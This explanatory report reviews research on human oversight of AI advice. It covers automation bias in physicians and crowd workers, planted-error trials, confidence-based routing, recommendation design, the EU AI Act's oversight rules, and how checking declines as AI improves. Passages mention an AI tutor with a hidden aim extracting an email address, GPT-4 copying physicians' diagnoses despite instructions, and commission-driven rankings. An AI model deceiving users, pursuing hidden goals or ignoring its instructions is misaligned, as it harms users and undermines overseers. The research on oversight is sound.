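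Attune comes closest to testing for a user's objective, because the right answer is whichever reply the original user preferred. It is also the hardest to interpret, because its questions leave out the earlier part of each conversation. In one example, the user preferred a reply that ended by asking about a film they had watched. Sonnet criticised the question about the film as out of place, and the assisted workers chose the other reply. That choice was reasonable without the missing conversation, even though it was not what the user wanted.

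### Were the assisted workers simply different?

Shi and colleagues describe their comparison as observational. They collected the assisted and unassisted answers in separate studies, and their records don't show that people were randomly assigned between them. Some groups were also small. All the unassisted judgements on the 640 robot questions came from just 11 people, so one unusually careful person could have affected the result.

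However, a difference in skill would not easily produce the main pattern. More skilled workers should do better whether Sonnet is right or wrong. The assisted workers did better where it was right and worse where it was wrong, as we would expect if they were following the model.

The same pattern appeared when a different model, Google's Gemini 3 Flash Preview, gave a different kind of help. It broke each question into smaller ones and filled in the answers it was confident about. Committee accuracy fell from 36.2% to 21.8% on questions that Gemini got wrong on its own, and rose by 11.5 points on those it got right. On one data set, Gemini filled in 96% of the smaller answers, so most workers were reviewing its reasoning and had little of their own to add.

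A randomized trial would still be better evidence of the effect's size. Xu and colleagues also recruited their assisted workers separately, and their result differs only in that these workers did slightly better, not worse, on questions the model got wrong. The choice of questions may explain this. Xu's team used the questions on which GPT-5-mini was least confident. Unassisted people answered only 19.3% of the ones it missed correctly, so assisted workers would have had few correct answers to abandon. Shi's team included questions on which the model was confidently wrong and people working alone did much better.

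### Choosing whose answer to use

If people are right on many of the questions that a model gets wrong, an organisation could collect both answers independently and choose between them. It would need some sign of which answer is right, and confidence is the obvious candidate. Both teams tested rules that use the human answer when the model's confidence appears low.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, the best rule raised accuracy only from the model's 68.9% to 69.3%. Shi and colleagues tried 260 combinations of data set, confidence measure and type of help. Even when they picked the best rule for each combination after seeing the results, accuracy averaged 0.3 percentage points lower than that of the better single source. Perfect choices between Sonnet's answers and those of unassisted committees would have given 78.0% accuracy, about 13 points above Sonnet alone.

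The rules fail because confidence is a poor guide to individual mistakes. A standard test is how often a randomly chosen right answer has higher confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one. Chance gives a score of 0.5, and a perfect score is 1. Sonnet's stated confidence scored 0.73. GPT-5-mini's scored about 0.5 on transcripts of suspicious assistants, the task where a supervisor might most want a warning.

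People and models seem to miss different things. Xu and colleagues studied conversations with an AI tutor that had a hidden aim, and found that people caught attempts to extract a researcher's email address, while the model caught suspicious links. Among household tasks with clearly specified objects and actions, people refused 48 unsafe tasks that Sonnet accepted, and Sonnet refused only two that people accepted.

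Such patterns have not yet produced a reliable rule for deciding which questions to send to a person. Shi and colleagues wrote the patterns from the earlier experiment into instructions for another model, GPT-5.4-mini, which read each question and made that decision. On average, this scored about one point worse than leaving every question to the AI, but the difference was not statistically significant. The rules improved results on deceptive messages but worsened them on questions about culture.

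Showing people the model's answers also undermines this kind of rule. In the insider-trading question, the model's confidence was low enough for the system to ask a person. An unassisted person would have corrected the mistake, but one who had read Sonnet's suggestions would have repeated it.

### Doctors and planted errors

Online workers may defer to a model because they know little about the subject. In *Trust or Verify?*, Qazi, Ali and colleagues (2025) planned a trial with physicians in Pakistan who had completed 20 hours of training in AI. The training covered what language models can do, how to write prompts and how to evaluate the output critically.

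The trial ran from June to August 2025. Each of 44 physicians had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases. They could consult conventional medical resources and advice from GPT-4o, a model OpenAI released in 2024. The researchers randomly assigned half the physicians to receive the model's unaltered advice. For the other half, they planted errors in the advice on three of the six cases. Three physicians, who didn't know which group each answer came from, graded the diagnoses, the evidence given for and against them, and the proposed next steps.

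*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports these results:

| Measure | Advice without planted errors | Advice with errors in three cases | Adjusted difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnostic reasoning score | 84.9% | 73.3% | −14.0 points |
| First-choice diagnosis correct | 90.5% | 76.1% | −18.3 points |

These averages include cases in which both groups received sound advice. If the planted errors did harm only in the three cases that contained them, they lowered the reasoning score on those cases by about 28 points. Using the advice was optional, and NEJM Clinician reports that about 70% of each group consulted it. When they consulted it may also have mattered, since Columbia DBMI's *The Persuasively Misinformed Patient* describes research in which physicians deferred more to AI advice they saw before forming a view.

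The physicians with flawed advice still named the right diagnosis first about three quarters of the time. Half of their cases contained an error, so they must have resisted or avoided many of the errors. Training and professional knowledge did not fully protect them, but the trial can't show whether the training helped, because every participant had received it.

### Would any wrong information do the same?

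Zwaan, Rodman and Shimizu object that wrong information from any source would have this effect. A physician who reads a plausible but false diagnosis in a colleague's note or a textbook may also be misled. If so, the trial measured how wrong information affects diagnosis, not a special tendency to trust a machine.

The objection is sound as a criticism of the label "automation bias". The trial varied whether the advice was right, but in both groups it came from ChatGPT. To isolate the influence of the source, researchers could give the same right and wrong advice, word for word, to two further groups and attribute it to a human specialist. The effect of automation would then be

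(accuracy with right AI advice − accuracy with wrong AI advice) − (accuracy with right specialist advice − accuracy with wrong specialist advice).

If wrong advice lowered the physicians' scores by 14 points whether it came from the AI or the specialist, the physicians would be no more gullible towards the AI than towards a person. If it lowered them by 14 points when it came from the AI and by six when it came from the specialist, eight of those 14 points would be due to the advice coming from the AI.

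The design would also need a group with no advice. The trial compares flawed advice with good advice, so part of the 14-point difference may come from help that only the group with good advice received. If physicians would have reached 73% without advice, the flawed advice did not lower their performance. Skitka's simulator experiment included people without an aid.

Recording some physicians' diagnoses both before and after they see the advice would show automation bias much more directly than a lower average does. Asking for a diagnosis first may make people more independent, so the trial would also need participants who give a diagnosis only after seeing the advice.

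The source of an uncorrected error affects the remedy, though it makes little difference to the patient. Warnings about AI could help if physicians trust machines too much, but if they are equally vulnerable to any confident claim, they need a way to check the claim against the patient's symptoms and test results.

### When users leave out the right answer

People without medical training can fail in the opposite way, by not using a correct suggestion. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (*Nature Medicine*, 2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 members of the British public everyday medical scenarios and asked them to name conditions that might explain the symptoms and decide what kind of care to seek. The researchers randomly assigned them to use one of three language models, all from 2024, or whatever source they would normally use at home.

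The models identified a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases when they received the scenarios directly. People using the same models did so in fewer than 34.5% of cases, and did no better than the group that used other sources.

Part of the loss occurred before the models suggested anything, because users often described the symptoms incompletely. But the models still mentioned a relevant condition in most conversations, and many users then left it out of their final answer. Like the workers when Sonnet's second or third suggestion was correct, these users had been shown the right answer. The models typically offered more than one possible condition, and users had no reliable way to tell which were good.

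## Which ways of arranging the correction work better?

Participants in the British trial of everyday medical scenarios often left out a correct suggestion, while physicians shown planted errors sometimes accepted them. A measure that reduces one fault can make the other worse. Suppose an AI gives 80 right answers and 20 wrong ones, and a warning leads the user to replace five more wrong answers with right ones. If the warning also leads her to replace ten right answers with wrong ones, she ends up with five fewer right answers than she would have had without it, and she has spent extra time.

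A countermeasure's effect therefore needs to be measured separately when the advice is wrong and when it is right, along with the time the countermeasure takes. Researchers often report only an average score, which mixes the two effects.

### Forming an opinion before seeing the AI's

One defence against anchoring is to have people decide before they see the AI's answer. Everett, Bunning and colleagues (2026) tested this in *From tool to teammate in a randomized controlled trial* with 70 American physicians, nearly all internal medicine specialists. Each had an hour to work through up to six written cases with a version of GPT-4 instructed to act as a diagnostic partner.

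One group pasted each case into the system and read its ranked diagnoses before answering. The other group answered first, using ordinary medical resources, then pasted in the case and their answers, and then kept or revised their answers. In both groups, the system could also produce a table comparing the physician's diagnoses with its own and criticising each one.

| Arrangement | Average score | Average time per case |
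|---|---|---|
| Physician without AI | 75% | – |
| Physician answers first, then sees the AI | 82% | 688 seconds |
| Physician sees the AI first | 85% | 631 seconds |
| AI alone | 87% | – |

The scores without AI are the first answers from the group that answered before seeing the AI's output. The three-point difference between the two orders was not statistically significant, but the researchers designed the trial to detect a ten-point difference, so it could easily have missed a smaller one. On the final diagnosis and the proposed next steps, which matter most to a patient, physicians who saw the AI's output first scored 8.9 points higher, a significant difference. The difference in time became significant, at 92 seconds, only after the researchers excluded six physicians who had not followed the instructions.

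Answering first therefore took somewhat longer and brought no measurable benefit. This is unsurprising when the AI is more accurate than the physician, because anything that keeps her closer to her own view then tends to lower her score. The researchers didn't plant any errors, so the trial can't show whether answering first protects people from bad advice. The closest evidence is that physicians who had answered first improved their diagnosis and next steps in 36% of cases after seeing the AI's output, and made them worse in 8%, nearly always by one point out of four.

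The order also affected the AI's answers. In a sample of 58 cases, the AI's list contained all three of the physician's diagnoses 48% of the time when the physician had pasted them in, and 3% when the AI had gone first. The researchers had told the model to ignore the physician's answers, but it evidently did not always do so. An AI list that copies the physician's diagnoses is a poor check on them. A hospital could avoid this by having the AI analyse the case separately and showing the result only after the physician has answered.

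In Green and Chen's experiment, people who made their own prediction before seeing the algorithm's did slightly better than those who saw it from the start. The algorithm's prediction never depended on the person's.

Everett and colleagues attribute the improvement more to the structured comparison than to the order. In an earlier trial with the same cases, an ordinary chatbot did not significantly improve physicians' performance, although the AI alone scored about as well as in the later trial. But 32% of the physicians in the earlier trial had never used generative AI, compared with 8% in the later one, so some of the improvement may have come from experience with these tools.

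### Forced reflection and evidence without a verdict

Answering first is one of several *cognitive forcing* techniques, which interrupt people before they can accept advice without thinking it through. Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos compared three of them in *To Trust or to Think* (2021), an experiment in which 199 people had to decide first, wait for the advice, or ask for it. These designs reduced overreliance compared with showing the advice and an explanation straight away, but participants gave the worst ratings to the designs that reduced it most. People who enjoy effortful thinking also benefited more.

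This result and the physicians' trial are compatible. Forcing people to think helps them resist wrong advice, which is useful if the AI is often wrong in ways they can detect. A model that outscores its users on most cases gives them less wrong advice to resist.

Another approach is to show people the AI's evidence without its conclusion. Jain, Bridgers and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Human-AI Complementarity*, where people checked whether AI-written statements were true. Showing the assistant's verdict, confidence and explanation led people to rely on it too much, while showing only its search results and evidence led to more appropriate reliance.

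This fits the results for Sonnet's suggestions, where people seemed to identify the model's favourite from its rationales even though the screen hid the ranking. A quotation from a source reveals less about the AI's preference than an argument does. But the AI still selects the evidence, and its selection can be as biased as an argument. A hotel site that showed only real guests' reviews could still choose flattering ones for the hotels that pay it most. Reading evidence also takes longer than reading a verdict, and doing so for 500 applicants would defeat most of the purpose of ranking them.

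### Signals about the quality of advice

People who can't tell good advice from bad could be told which is likely to be which. *Mitigating Automation Bias in Physician-LLM Diagnostic Reasoning Using Behavioral Nudges* (Qazi, Ali and colleagues, 2026) reports a test of this idea by the group that had planted errors in GPT-4o's advice. In this second trial, 72 physicians with training in AI diagnosed six written cases. They could consult advice from ChatGPT-5.1, which contained serious planted errors in three of the cases.

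Half the physicians saw only the advice. The other half also saw ChatGPT's accuracy on a benchmark, to give them a realistic idea of how often it errs. For each case, they also saw a numerical accuracy rating with a coloured traffic light. This rating averaged the scores that three language models from different families gave the advice.

Physicians with the signals scored 7.6 percentage points higher in diagnostic reasoning, averaged across all six cases (95% confidence interval 1.4 to 13.9). If the signals made no difference where the advice was sound, they raised scores by about 15 points where it was flawed. The gain on the flawed cases would be larger if the signals also lowered scores on the others by making physicians doubt sound advice. Physicians received both signals together, so the comparison can't show which of them helped.

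The traffic light was tested under favourable conditions, because the researchers had inserted the errors into ChatGPT's advice and the other models had no particular reason to share them. Models trained on similar text may naturally make some of the same mistakes, and if three models shared a misconception, the traffic light would show a reassuring colour for a wrong diagnosis. Sonnet's and GPT-5-mini's confidence in their own answers was a weak guide to their mistakes, so asking other models is a sensible alternative, but it needs testing on errors that arise naturally.

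The signal would also have to match the user's objective. Asking three models whether a diagnosis is correct tests what the physician wants to know. If the models were instead asked whether a shopper is likely to buy the top item, they would approve a misaligned ranking.

### Raising awareness of one's own bias

In Wilson and colleagues' study of CV screening, people largely reproduced a simulated AI's racial preferences. The researchers also varied whether participants screened the CVs before or after taking an implicit association test, a sorting exercise of about five minutes that measures unconscious associations, in this case between race and social status. Employers use similar tests in bias training.

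People who screened applicants before taking the test tended to favour white applicants more for well-paid jobs than for badly paid ones. Among those who took the test first, this difference shrank or reversed. For well-paid jobs, preference for black applicants rose by 13.0 percentage points and preference for Hispanic applicants by 12.7. For Asian applicants, the change came from badly paid jobs, where preference for them fell by 12.6 points.

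The overall interaction between task order and job type was statistically significant, but none of the comparisons between individual groups was, so the 13-point difference is only a trend.

The test seems to have changed which applicants people leaned towards, but there is no sign that it changed how closely they followed the AI. Such a shift helps when the AI's bias agrees with a stereotype, because it counteracts that bias. When the AI already favours black applicants for well-paid jobs, the same shift pushes people further in the AI's direction. A test that made people more independent of the AI would reduce the effect of its bias in both cases.

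### Choosing recommendations for their effect on the person

The measures so far take the AI's advice as given and try to improve how people respond to it. A designer can also start from how people respond and choose the advice accordingly. *Designing Algorithmic Recommendations to Achieve Human–AI Complementarity* (McLaughlin and Spiess, 2024) does this for yes-or-no decisions such as whether to hire someone.

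Their algorithm can recommend hiring (R = 1), recommend rejection (R = 0) or stay silent. Let A be the manager's own decision when the algorithm is silent, with 1 for hiring and 0 for rejecting. Let C be 1 if she would comply with a recommendation and 0 if she would ignore it. The model assumes that a recommendation never pushes her in the opposite direction. If τ is the benefit of hiring an applicant instead of rejecting them, the expected value of the final decisions is

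E[value of A] + E[τ · C · (1 − A) · 1(R = 1)] − E[τ · C · A · 1(R = 0)].

The symbol 1(R = 1) equals one when the algorithm recommends hiring and zero otherwise, and 1(R = 0) works the same way for rejection. The second term covers applicants whom the manager would have rejected and now hires. The third covers those she would have hired and now rejects. All other applicants appear only in the first term, because the recommendation doesn't change the decision about them. The designer should therefore ask whether hiring is a good idea among the applicants for whom the recommendation would change the decision. The answer can differ from the answer for all similar applicants.

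Suppose an algorithm must give ten applicants the same recommendation because it has no data on which job they want. Six are engineers, all good, and four are salespeople, only one of them good. Since seven of the ten are good, the most accurate recommendation for the group is to hire, and a manager who follows it makes seven right decisions. But she already knows that the engineers are good and would hire them anyway. She is unsure about the salespeople, three of whom are bad. If the algorithm instead recommends rejecting all ten, and she overrides it for the engineers but follows it for the salespeople, she makes nine right decisions.

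If she follows the less accurate recommendation every time, she makes three right decisions. In this example, that recommendation is better for her than the more accurate one only if she follows her own judgement on at least two thirds of the engineers.

McLaughlin and Spiess ran an online experiment in which 1,083 people each made hiring decisions on 25 imaginary applicants. Participants knew each applicant's role. Engineers were always good, as were 60% of sales applicants and 40% of communications applicants. The algorithm's only input was the applicant's personality type, labelled A to E. Someone who made the best possible use of either fact alone would be right 76% of the time. Participants earned a bonus if their decision on a randomly chosen applicant was correct.

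| Recommendations | Correct decisions | Departures from the advice |
|---|---|---|
| None | 69.5% | – |
| Most accurate for all applicants | 76.2% | 19.7% |
| Most accurate for all, but silent on some types | 78.8% | 23.5% |
| Most accurate for sales and communications only | 81.6% | 25.6% |
| Most accurate for those two, but silent on some types | 80.1% | 28.2% |

The ordinary recommendations raised people's performance to the level of the algorithm alone. The recommendations aimed at the uncertain roles raised it above that level, closing 23% of the gap between the algorithm's best performance and a perfect score. The two versions differed only for personality type E, for which hiring was the better choice across all roles but rejection was better when engineers were excluded.

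In theory the last design in the table was the best, and a perfectly rational person using it would have made only one mistake in 25. But participants did no better with it than with the simpler design. McLaughlin and Spiess suggest that people do worse when a design is more complex, and that their unaided decisions are noisy.

The experiment gave participants unusually good conditions for overriding the algorithm. They could see which combinations of role and personality were good, they knew what the algorithm was missing, and one of the three roles needed no judgement. The participants in earlier experiments who followed wrong advice nearly as readily as right advice would suit this design poorly, because it deliberately includes advice they must reject.

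A company would also have to find out where its managers need help. The paper proposes training the algorithm on past cases that people decided without it, emphasising the ones they got wrong. This assumes that people are more willing to follow recommendations where their own judgement is worse. A company that doesn't want to assume this can randomise recommendations and measure their effect on the final result.

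For ranked lists, the same reasoning would mean promoting an item if seeing it near the top improves the user's choice, even if another item has a higher predicted value. But the formula works for any measure of value. In the paper, the goal is the designer's, and the manager may have different preferences. A travel site could replace the quality of the hire with commission and use the method to find the hotels whose promotion most reliably changes what travellers book. Neither of the shortlist models covers this kind of strategic algorithm.

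### Combining two rankings

A person who corrects an AI's ranking has already seen it. Alternatively, the person and the AI can rank the options separately, and a fixed rule can combine their rankings. *First Steps Towards Human-AI Ranking Aggregation* (Karge, Ferguson and colleagues, 2026) describes a simple rule. Each party gives every option a number for how implausible it is, starting from 0 for the most plausible. The rule adds the two numbers for each option, and the option with the lowest total wins.

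Suppose a doctor and a program each consider three diagnoses:

| Diagnosis | Doctor | Program | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flu | 0 | 4 | 4 |
| Cold | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| Pneumonia | 5 | 0 | 5 |

The doctor's first choice is flu and the program's is pneumonia, but the combined list puts a cold first. Both rated a cold almost as likely as their own first choice, and both had strong evidence against the other's. If the doctor had only chosen whether to accept the program's first choice, the result would have been flu or pneumonia.

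The numbers are more useful here than the order. Adding positions would give each diagnosis a total of four, because one list is the exact reverse of the other. But people and programs may use different scales. If the program multiplied all its numbers by ten, its order would stay the same, but pneumonia would win with the lowest total, 5, against 11 for a cold and 40 for flu. Someone has to convert the numbers to a common scale and decide how much weight to give each party, ideally based on their past accuracy.

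The doctor's independence from the program also matters. If the doctor had read the program's list first and adopted its numbers, the rule would count those numbers twice and select pneumonia.

Karge and colleagues model this problem for a panel. Each member forms an opinion, sees the AI's first choice, and copies it with probability π. If the AI is right with probability p and a member alone is right with probability q, the member's final vote is right with probability

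π · p + (1 − π) · q.

A better AI therefore improves every member's vote. It can still make the panel worse. Take nine doctors choosing between two diagnoses, each right 70% of the time and erring independently. Their majority is right 90% of the time. Now let each of them copy, half the time, an AI that is right 80% of the time. Each doctor's own accuracy rises to 75%, but the majority's falls to 83%. The doctors used to make different mistakes that the vote could outweigh, and now many of them make the AI's mistake together. (These figures are this report's own calculation from the model.)

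The paper is theoretical and includes no human data, and its guarantees cover only each party's first choice. Collecting two independent rankings also takes time. A doctor can rank three diagnoses before looking at the AI's list, but a recruiter can't do the same for 1,000 applicants. She could rank a random sample of 20 that the AI has also ranked, which would at least show where the two rankings differ.

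Combining also assumes that both rankings are meant to answer the same question. If they are, adding them can cancel errors that differ between the two. But if a traveller adds a hotel site's commission-driven ranking to her own, the commission influences the result, which it would not have done if she had used only her own list.

### Learning from outcomes

People might make better corrections if they learned afterwards whether they had been right. Berger, Burton and colleagues (2026), in *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy*, re-examined the 74 studies in Vaccaro and colleagues' review. In the typical study, people worked through about 30 cases in one session, without practice and without being told whether their answers were right. Only ten studies had a condition in which participants learned the correct answer after each case.

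The researchers measured *synergy* as the difference between the pair and the better member alone, in standard deviations:

| Studies | Without outcome feedback | With outcome feedback |
|---|---|---|
| All | −0.17 | 0.12 |
| Those where the AI explained its advice | −0.31 | 0.30 |

In studies where the AI gave no explanation, feedback was not associated with any difference. The researchers suggest that an explanation helps mainly when people can learn from results whether to believe it. For example, an applicant's score may come with the explanation that he changed jobs often. Recruiters who later see how such applicants turn out can learn whether that is a good reason. Without those results, they can only judge how convincing it sounds.

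These comparisons are between studies that differed in many other ways, and none of the 74 varied feedback within one experiment. The estimates are also imprecise, and even the estimate for explained advice with feedback could plausibly be slightly negative.

Green and Chen's experiment, which predates the studies in the review, varied whether people received feedback, and those who received it did worse. But a single outcome is weak evidence of how good a risk estimate was. Telling someone that one borrower defaulted is less clear feedback than telling them that a photograph showed a finch. Berger and colleagues note that noisy or delayed feedback hinders learning.

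Users of rankings seldom get clear feedback. A recruiter sees results only for the applicants she picks, so if she never departs from the AI's list, she never tests her own judgement. The results also arrive late. By the time a new employee's performance is clear, she may have screened hundreds more people and forgotten why she chose him.

Feedback can mislead when the ranking is misaligned. A viewer who enjoys the top-ranked film has had a good result, but he doesn't learn that the film he would have loved was ranked 300th.

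An organisation can create some of the missing feedback by interviewing a few randomly chosen applicants from outside the shortlist each month. Interviewers would not be told where the AI had ranked each applicant, and recruiters would then see how these applicants compared with the shortlisted ones. Some of the interviews would go to weak applicants, but this is one of the few ways to learn about strong applicants the shortlist left out.

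### Human oversight in law

The European Union's AI Act makes human correction a legal safeguard. Article 14 requires providers of high-risk AI systems, including those used for recruitment and credit scoring, to design them so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret its output, and disregard or reverse that output in a particular case. The design must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency they may have to rely too much on the system, especially when it gives recommendations for decisions that people will make.

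These duties were due to apply from August 2026. The National Law Review reports in *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) that an amending law, in force since July, moved the high-risk duties to 2 December 2027 for uses such as recruitment and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products.

The evidence so far suggests that warning people about bias gives modest protection. Warnings about a biased search ranking reduced its effect but did not remove it, and a warning about discrimination made no detectable difference to how much European professionals relied on an AI. The second Qazi trial had better results with signals about particular cases, which tell people where to look as well as to be careful.

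In *Human Oversight of Automated Decision-Making* (2025), the European Data Protection Supervisor, which oversees data protection in EU institutions, questions several assumptions, including that automation leaves human judgement unaffected, that a person and a machine work better together, that explanations improve oversight, and that oversight can make up for a defective system. On explanations, it cites an experiment in which 220 clinicians chose antidepressants for fictional patients. They chose less accurately when a wrong recommendation came with a limited explanation that was easy to understand.

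Other assumptions concern the overseer's position at work. From 2014 to 2019, Polish employment offices used an algorithm that sorted unemployed people into three categories, which determined how much help they could get. Advisers had the authority to change a person's category, but they had heavy workloads, little training and no clear guidance on when to do it. Some local managers discouraged or forbade changes, so their advisers could recognise an error and still leave it in place.

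The European Union paper adopts four conditions for effective oversight from earlier research. The person needs a means of intervening, the relevant information, real freedom to override the system, and intentions that suit the role. Australia's automated debt-recovery scheme, Robodebt, failed the last condition. Staff formally had to check debt notices before they went out, but targets rewarded the number of notices over their accuracy, and many staff passed notices on without reviewing them properly.

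The conditions are necessary, but they don't guarantee that people will catch errors. The students in Skitka's study could check every instruction and still obeyed most of the wrong ones.

Ben Green, one of the researchers behind the bail and loan experiments, draws a stronger conclusion in *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022). He surveyed 41 policies and argues that people can't do the oversight most of them require. He thinks such policies can do harm because they make a faulty algorithm look safe and let the agencies and companies responsible for it blame the person overseeing it. He proposes that an agency should first have to justify using an algorithm at all, then produce evidence that its planned oversight works, and submit both to public review.

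An agency could gather that evidence for a ranking tool by planting known errors in a sample of lists, as the physicians' trials did. It would then record how many errors its staff correct, how many sound recommendations they reject, and how long they take.

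## Does correction weaken as the AI becomes more capable?

Staff who find errors planted in the output of today's AI may do worse at correcting its successor. A more accurate AI makes fewer errors for them to find and gives more right answers that they could mistakenly change. It also gives them less reason to check.

### When the AI is the better of the two

The broadest evidence comes from Vaccaro and colleagues, who drew 370 comparisons from 106 experiments. On average, the human-AI pair scored 0.23 standard deviations (Hedges' *g*) lower than the better of the person or the AI alone.

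People and AI working together beat both people alone and the AI alone by 0.46 when people were better than the AI, but fell 0.54 below the AI alone when the AI was better. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's output, so when the pair did worse than the AI alone, overrides did more harm than good, as with the radiologists' MRI readings.

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are better at a task are also better at judging when to trust the AI. But the pattern can arise even if the reviewer's judgement stays the same. Suppose she corrects 30% of the AI's errors and wrongly overturns 5% of its right answers:

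| AI's accuracy | Errors corrected per 100 cases | Right answers spoiled | Accuracy after review | Share of the gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 9 | 3.5 | 75.5% | 0.18 |
| 90% | 3 | 4.5 | 88.5% | −0.15 |
| 98% | 0.6 | 4.9 | 93.7% | −2.15 |

Her review stops helping once the AI is wrong in fewer than one case in seven. To keep helping beyond that point, she would have to override less often or choose her cases better.

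People still gain from working with a stronger AI, since pairs outperformed people alone by 0.74 where the AI was better. The loss also depended on the task. It averaged 0.27 when people chose among fixed options, as they do with a ranked list. When they created open-ended content, there was a gain of 0.19, which was not statistically significant.

The review's experiments end in June 2023, and most tested older kinds of AI. They also differ in many ways besides the AI's relative strength, so the split doesn't prove that a better AI causes worse correction. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the review found no overall effect among the studies from 2022–23, which might suggest that the losses were fading.

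A newer review by the same team, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), doesn't support that reading. It includes generative AI and finds an average loss of 0.35 compared with the better of the person or the AI alone. The two reviews' margins of error overlap, so this isn't good evidence that correction has become worse either. The new review has 1,955 comparisons with people alone but only 171 that also measured the AI alone, so most of this research can't show whether people made the AI's answers worse.

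### Better advice and less checking

In the early 2020s, Dell'Acqua, in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*, varied the AI's accuracy while keeping the task the same for 181 professional recruiters. Each read 44 job applications one at a time and decided whom to interview for a software job, judging only mathematical ability. The applications described real people who had taken a maths test in an international survey of adult skills, so each decision had a known right answer.

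Dell'Acqua randomly assigned recruiters to work without AI or with an AI that was right about 75%, about 85% or nearly 100% of the time, and told them how accurate it was. Recruiters learned whether they had been right on the first 12 applications, but not on the 32 that counted. More accurate recruiters earned a larger bonus, up to $20.

The table leaves out 19 recruiters who failed an attention check. For the groups with AI, each figure is the average without AI plus the AI's estimated effect. The last column gives a score from 1 to 10 that also reflects how confident recruiters were in each decision.

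| AI | Advice followed | Seconds per application | Correct decisions | Accuracy score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | – | 20 | 72% | 7.08 |
| 75% accurate | 53% | 30 | 75% | 7.37 |
| 85% accurate | 74% | 19 | 74% | 7.16 |
| Nearly always right | 85% | 19 | 85% | 7.84 |

Recruiters with the 75% AI followed it less and spent about ten seconds longer on each application than those with the 85% AI. They did not open significantly more sections, so they may have thought longer about the same information. Dell'Acqua concludes that good advice leads people to "fall asleep at the wheel". But recruiters with the 85% AI took about as long as those with no AI, so the weaker AI may instead have made people more careful.

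The evidence that the weaker AI led to better decisions is thin. The difference in the accuracy score was borderline significant (p = 0.05 to 0.06), and the difference in correct decisions was not close to significant. More experienced recruiters accounted for most of the benefit, although this finding comes from comparing smaller groups.

The AI's own accuracy matters more to an employer. The 85% AI would have made about 85% of decisions correctly by itself, but recruiters using it got only 74% right. They departed from its advice in 26% of cases, although it was wrong in only about 15%. Their corrections increased the number of errors by about 70%, while corrections by recruiters with the weaker AI left the number almost unchanged. An employer interested only in accuracy would therefore have done best to use the better AI and always follow its advice.

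### The cost of checking

Dell'Acqua explains the drop in effort with a model in which a recruiter can either make an effort to find the right answer or rely on the AI's signal. She makes the effort only when the signal leaves enough doubt. A more precise AI leaves less doubt, so she checks less and some of its remaining errors get through.

A simpler calculation shows the same effect. Let *c* be the cost of checking one recommendation, *e* the AI's error rate and *L* the loss from an uncaught error. If a check always finds the error, it pays only when

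eL > c.

Suppose a check costs $2 and an uncaught error costs $50. Checking pays if the AI is wrong more than 4% of the time. At an error rate of 10%, a reviewer checks everything and no errors get through. At 3%, she checks nothing, and 30 errors get through in every 1,000 cases. The more accurate AI leads to more uncaught errors, but the total cost per 1,000 cases falls from $2,000 in checks to $1,500 in losses, so someone who bears both costs is right to stop checking.

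The result is different when the reviewer bears only part of the loss. Suppose checking each case takes an employee $2 worth of effort, and she bears only $10 of the $50 loss from each uncaught error. She stops checking when the error rate falls below 20%. At a 10% error rate, the uncaught errors cost $5,000 per 1,000 cases, but $2,000 worth of checking would have prevented them. A worse AI, with a 21% error rate, would have cost less overall because she would have kept checking.

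Her employer could offer a bonus for each error she finds, but the bonus has to exceed *c*/*e*, which is $20 when one recommendation in ten is wrong and $2,000 when one in 1,000 is. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder* reports a similar conclusion from Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, that organisations may find it harder and more expensive to motivate people to oversee AI as it becomes more reliable. They call this the human-AI contracting paradox.

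The employer can spend less by planting errors in another 2% of cases, which lowers the necessary bonus from $2,000 to about $95. This works only if the planted errors resemble the real ones, because otherwise the reviewer learns to look for the wrong kind of error.

Checks also miss errors. If a check finds half of them, checking is worthwhile only if the AI is wrong more than 8% of the time. Misaligned rankings are an extreme case because reviewers can rarely recognise one from a single list. Checking each list may therefore not be worthwhile even if most lists serve the wrong goal.

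### When a person's knowledge stops adding value

Even a diligent person may have less to add as an algorithm learns. Chen, Hu and Li (2022), in *Algorithmic Decision-Making Safeguarded by Human Knowledge*, study an algorithm that recommends a number, such as a price or a sales forecast, and a person who sets an upper limit. If the algorithm recommends Xₐ and the person's limit is Xₕ, the final decision is the smaller of the two. Where l(x) is the loss from choosing x, the person's contribution is worth

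E[(l(Xₐ) − l(Xₕ)) · 1(Xₕ ≤ Xₐ)].

The last factor means the limit matters only when it changes the decision. The limit helps if it is usually closer to the best choice than the recommendation it replaces.

Suppose a shop will sell 100 units. The algorithm forecasts sales by averaging *n* past observations, which vary around 100 with a standard deviation of 20. Its average squared error is 400/*n*. The manager believes sales can't exceed 95, so her limit has a squared error of 25. The paper's conditions show that the limit helps when *n* is at most 8 and does harm when *n* is 16 or more. They don't determine whether it helps when *n* is between 9 and 15.

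A limit of 105 would never make a forecast less accurate, because it only replaces forecasts that are further from the truth than 105 is. But it would apply less often as the algorithm gained observations. The algorithm's forecast exceeds 105 about 16% of the time with 16 observations and almost never with 400.

Chen and colleagues conclude that human knowledge usually stops helping if the algorithm approaches the best decision as data accumulate and the person's limit doesn't improve. They also describe exceptions where more data doesn't lead the algorithm to the best decision. For example, a fuel-pricing algorithm that ignores a competitor can settle on too high a price, and a manager can improve it by matching a nearby station's price. People can also help when an algorithm assumes the wrong relationship between price and demand, or learns from corrupted data.

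The paper assumes that the person and the algorithm have the same objective, but its formula also applies when they don't. Suppose the shop's supplier designed the forecast to sell more stock, and it settles on 120 units as data accumulate. The manager's limit of 95 reduces the squared error from 400 to 25. This limit harmed a forecast without this slant that used 16 observations, but here it helps however much data the algorithm has.

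### More output than people can review

More capable AI also produces more work to check. In *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review*, He, Agarwal and colleagues (2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of using AI to double the number of code changes each engineer completed. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of changes as written by AI.

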